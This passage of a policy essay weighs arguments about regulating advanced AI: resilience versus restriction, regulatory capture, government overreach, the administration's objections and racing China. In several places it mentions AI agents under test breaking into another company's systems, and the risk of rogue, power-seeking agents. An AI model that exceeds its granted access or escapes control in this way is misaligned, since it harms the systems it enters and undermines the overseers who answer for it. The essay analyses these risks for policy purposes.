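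Governments have misjudged new technologies before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. Officials also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. If the restrictions had lasted, the public would have lost those benefits without knowing it.

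Kapoor and Narayanan also think that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands will fail. Nuclear controls work, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to commercial ones, then perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

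They recommend resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, with no restriction on owning a computer. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get similar help. This would also be useful against rogue agents, since the July attackers got in partly through credentials left exposed on the internet, which a criminal could use as easily as an agent.

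Most of this case concerns misuse, however, and it is less convincing when applied to power-seeking. It is harsh to restrict a toolmaker because a customer might commit a crime, but a company testing its own agents is directly responsible when they break into another company. It also matters little that rivals will catch up in a few months if the danger comes from the most capable model, which by definition only one company has. Judged by the three features, a law requiring companies to report such break-ins is hardly extraordinary, but a ban on superintelligence would be, even if Congress passed it in the normal way. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves favour transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers.

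Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. They may also lobby for weak federal rules that override strong state ones. Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew this suspicion. Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

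Amodei replied to the critic Nathan Calvin that harsh scrutiny of companies like his was healthy. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that the company had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was politically unpopular and had argued for a stronger version. Both men may be right about the facts. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that suits it. The risk of capture is a good reason to choose rules that leave officials little room to do favours, such as fixed reporting deadlines, but not to go without rules, since some companies would benefit from that too.

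The danger of state overreach is also real. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of official control over AI. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A government could punish such a company much more effectively with a halt order. Legislators should consider how both the present administration and the next might use that power, whichever they trust more.

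### The administration's objections

President Trump rejects any new restrictions. In posts on 14 September, he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies, and urged people not to "kill the Golden Goose" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He is arguing that new laws would add little to existing powers and could damage an industry that America leads, and that argument deserves an answer despite the insults.

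Legal powers already exist, but they are poorly suited to this risk, because hacking cases often require a human who intended the crime and consumer-protection cases require a misleading claim. The president's argument about the industry's value is stronger, since a rule that drove leading companies abroad could make the country poorer without reducing the risk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions" and put the responsibility on the laboratories, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). Asked about executives who want regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called in September for the industry to slow its most advanced work.

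The line is partly right, since nothing stops a worried company from spending less on the research that worries it. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to a rival that doesn't. Bessent understands this problem, because in the same interview he used it to explain why the United States can't slow down: "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese." An American law can solve the problem between American companies by binding all of them at once, but it can't bind China.

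### If China does not slow down

If Congress slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, the world might face much the same risk of losing control of AI, with the United States less able to influence what happens. Bessent told Axios that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but lack guardrails. If he is right, a law that gave China the lead could leave the most capable systems with less careful developers.

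The objection that a measure would help China is much stronger against some measures than others. China gains almost nothing when an American company reports a break-in, seals its test environment properly or keeps a working off switch. It might gain a great deal if Congress limited American companies to a tenth of their computing power for AI research. A legislator who hears the objection should ask how many weeks the measure would delay American companies and how many weeks ahead of China they are.

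The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race will control what they have built. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 4% and lowers the chance that China dominates AI from 30% to 15%. Because racing adds 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk and removes 15 points of dominance risk, it is the better choice only if Chinese dominance would be more than 2/15, or about 13%, as bad as the catastrophe. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other. If racing did not change the chance of catastrophe, the case for going faster would be easy.

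China's leaders have their own reasons to avoid a system that nobody can control, so some cooperation may be possible without much trust. In New York in September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI, including the risk of rogue agents and attacks by non-state groups. Stan reports that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. At about the same time, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

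Trump's tone had changed by November. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

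These talks fall far short of a joint slowdown, which would require each country to check what the other was doing in its data centres. A warning system requires less cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, while they still had missiles pointed at each other, because neither wanted an accidental war. But a government can use a hotline for AI incidents only to share what it already knows. OpenAI itself did not know about the July incident for nine days, and no federal law required it to tell the US government when it found out.
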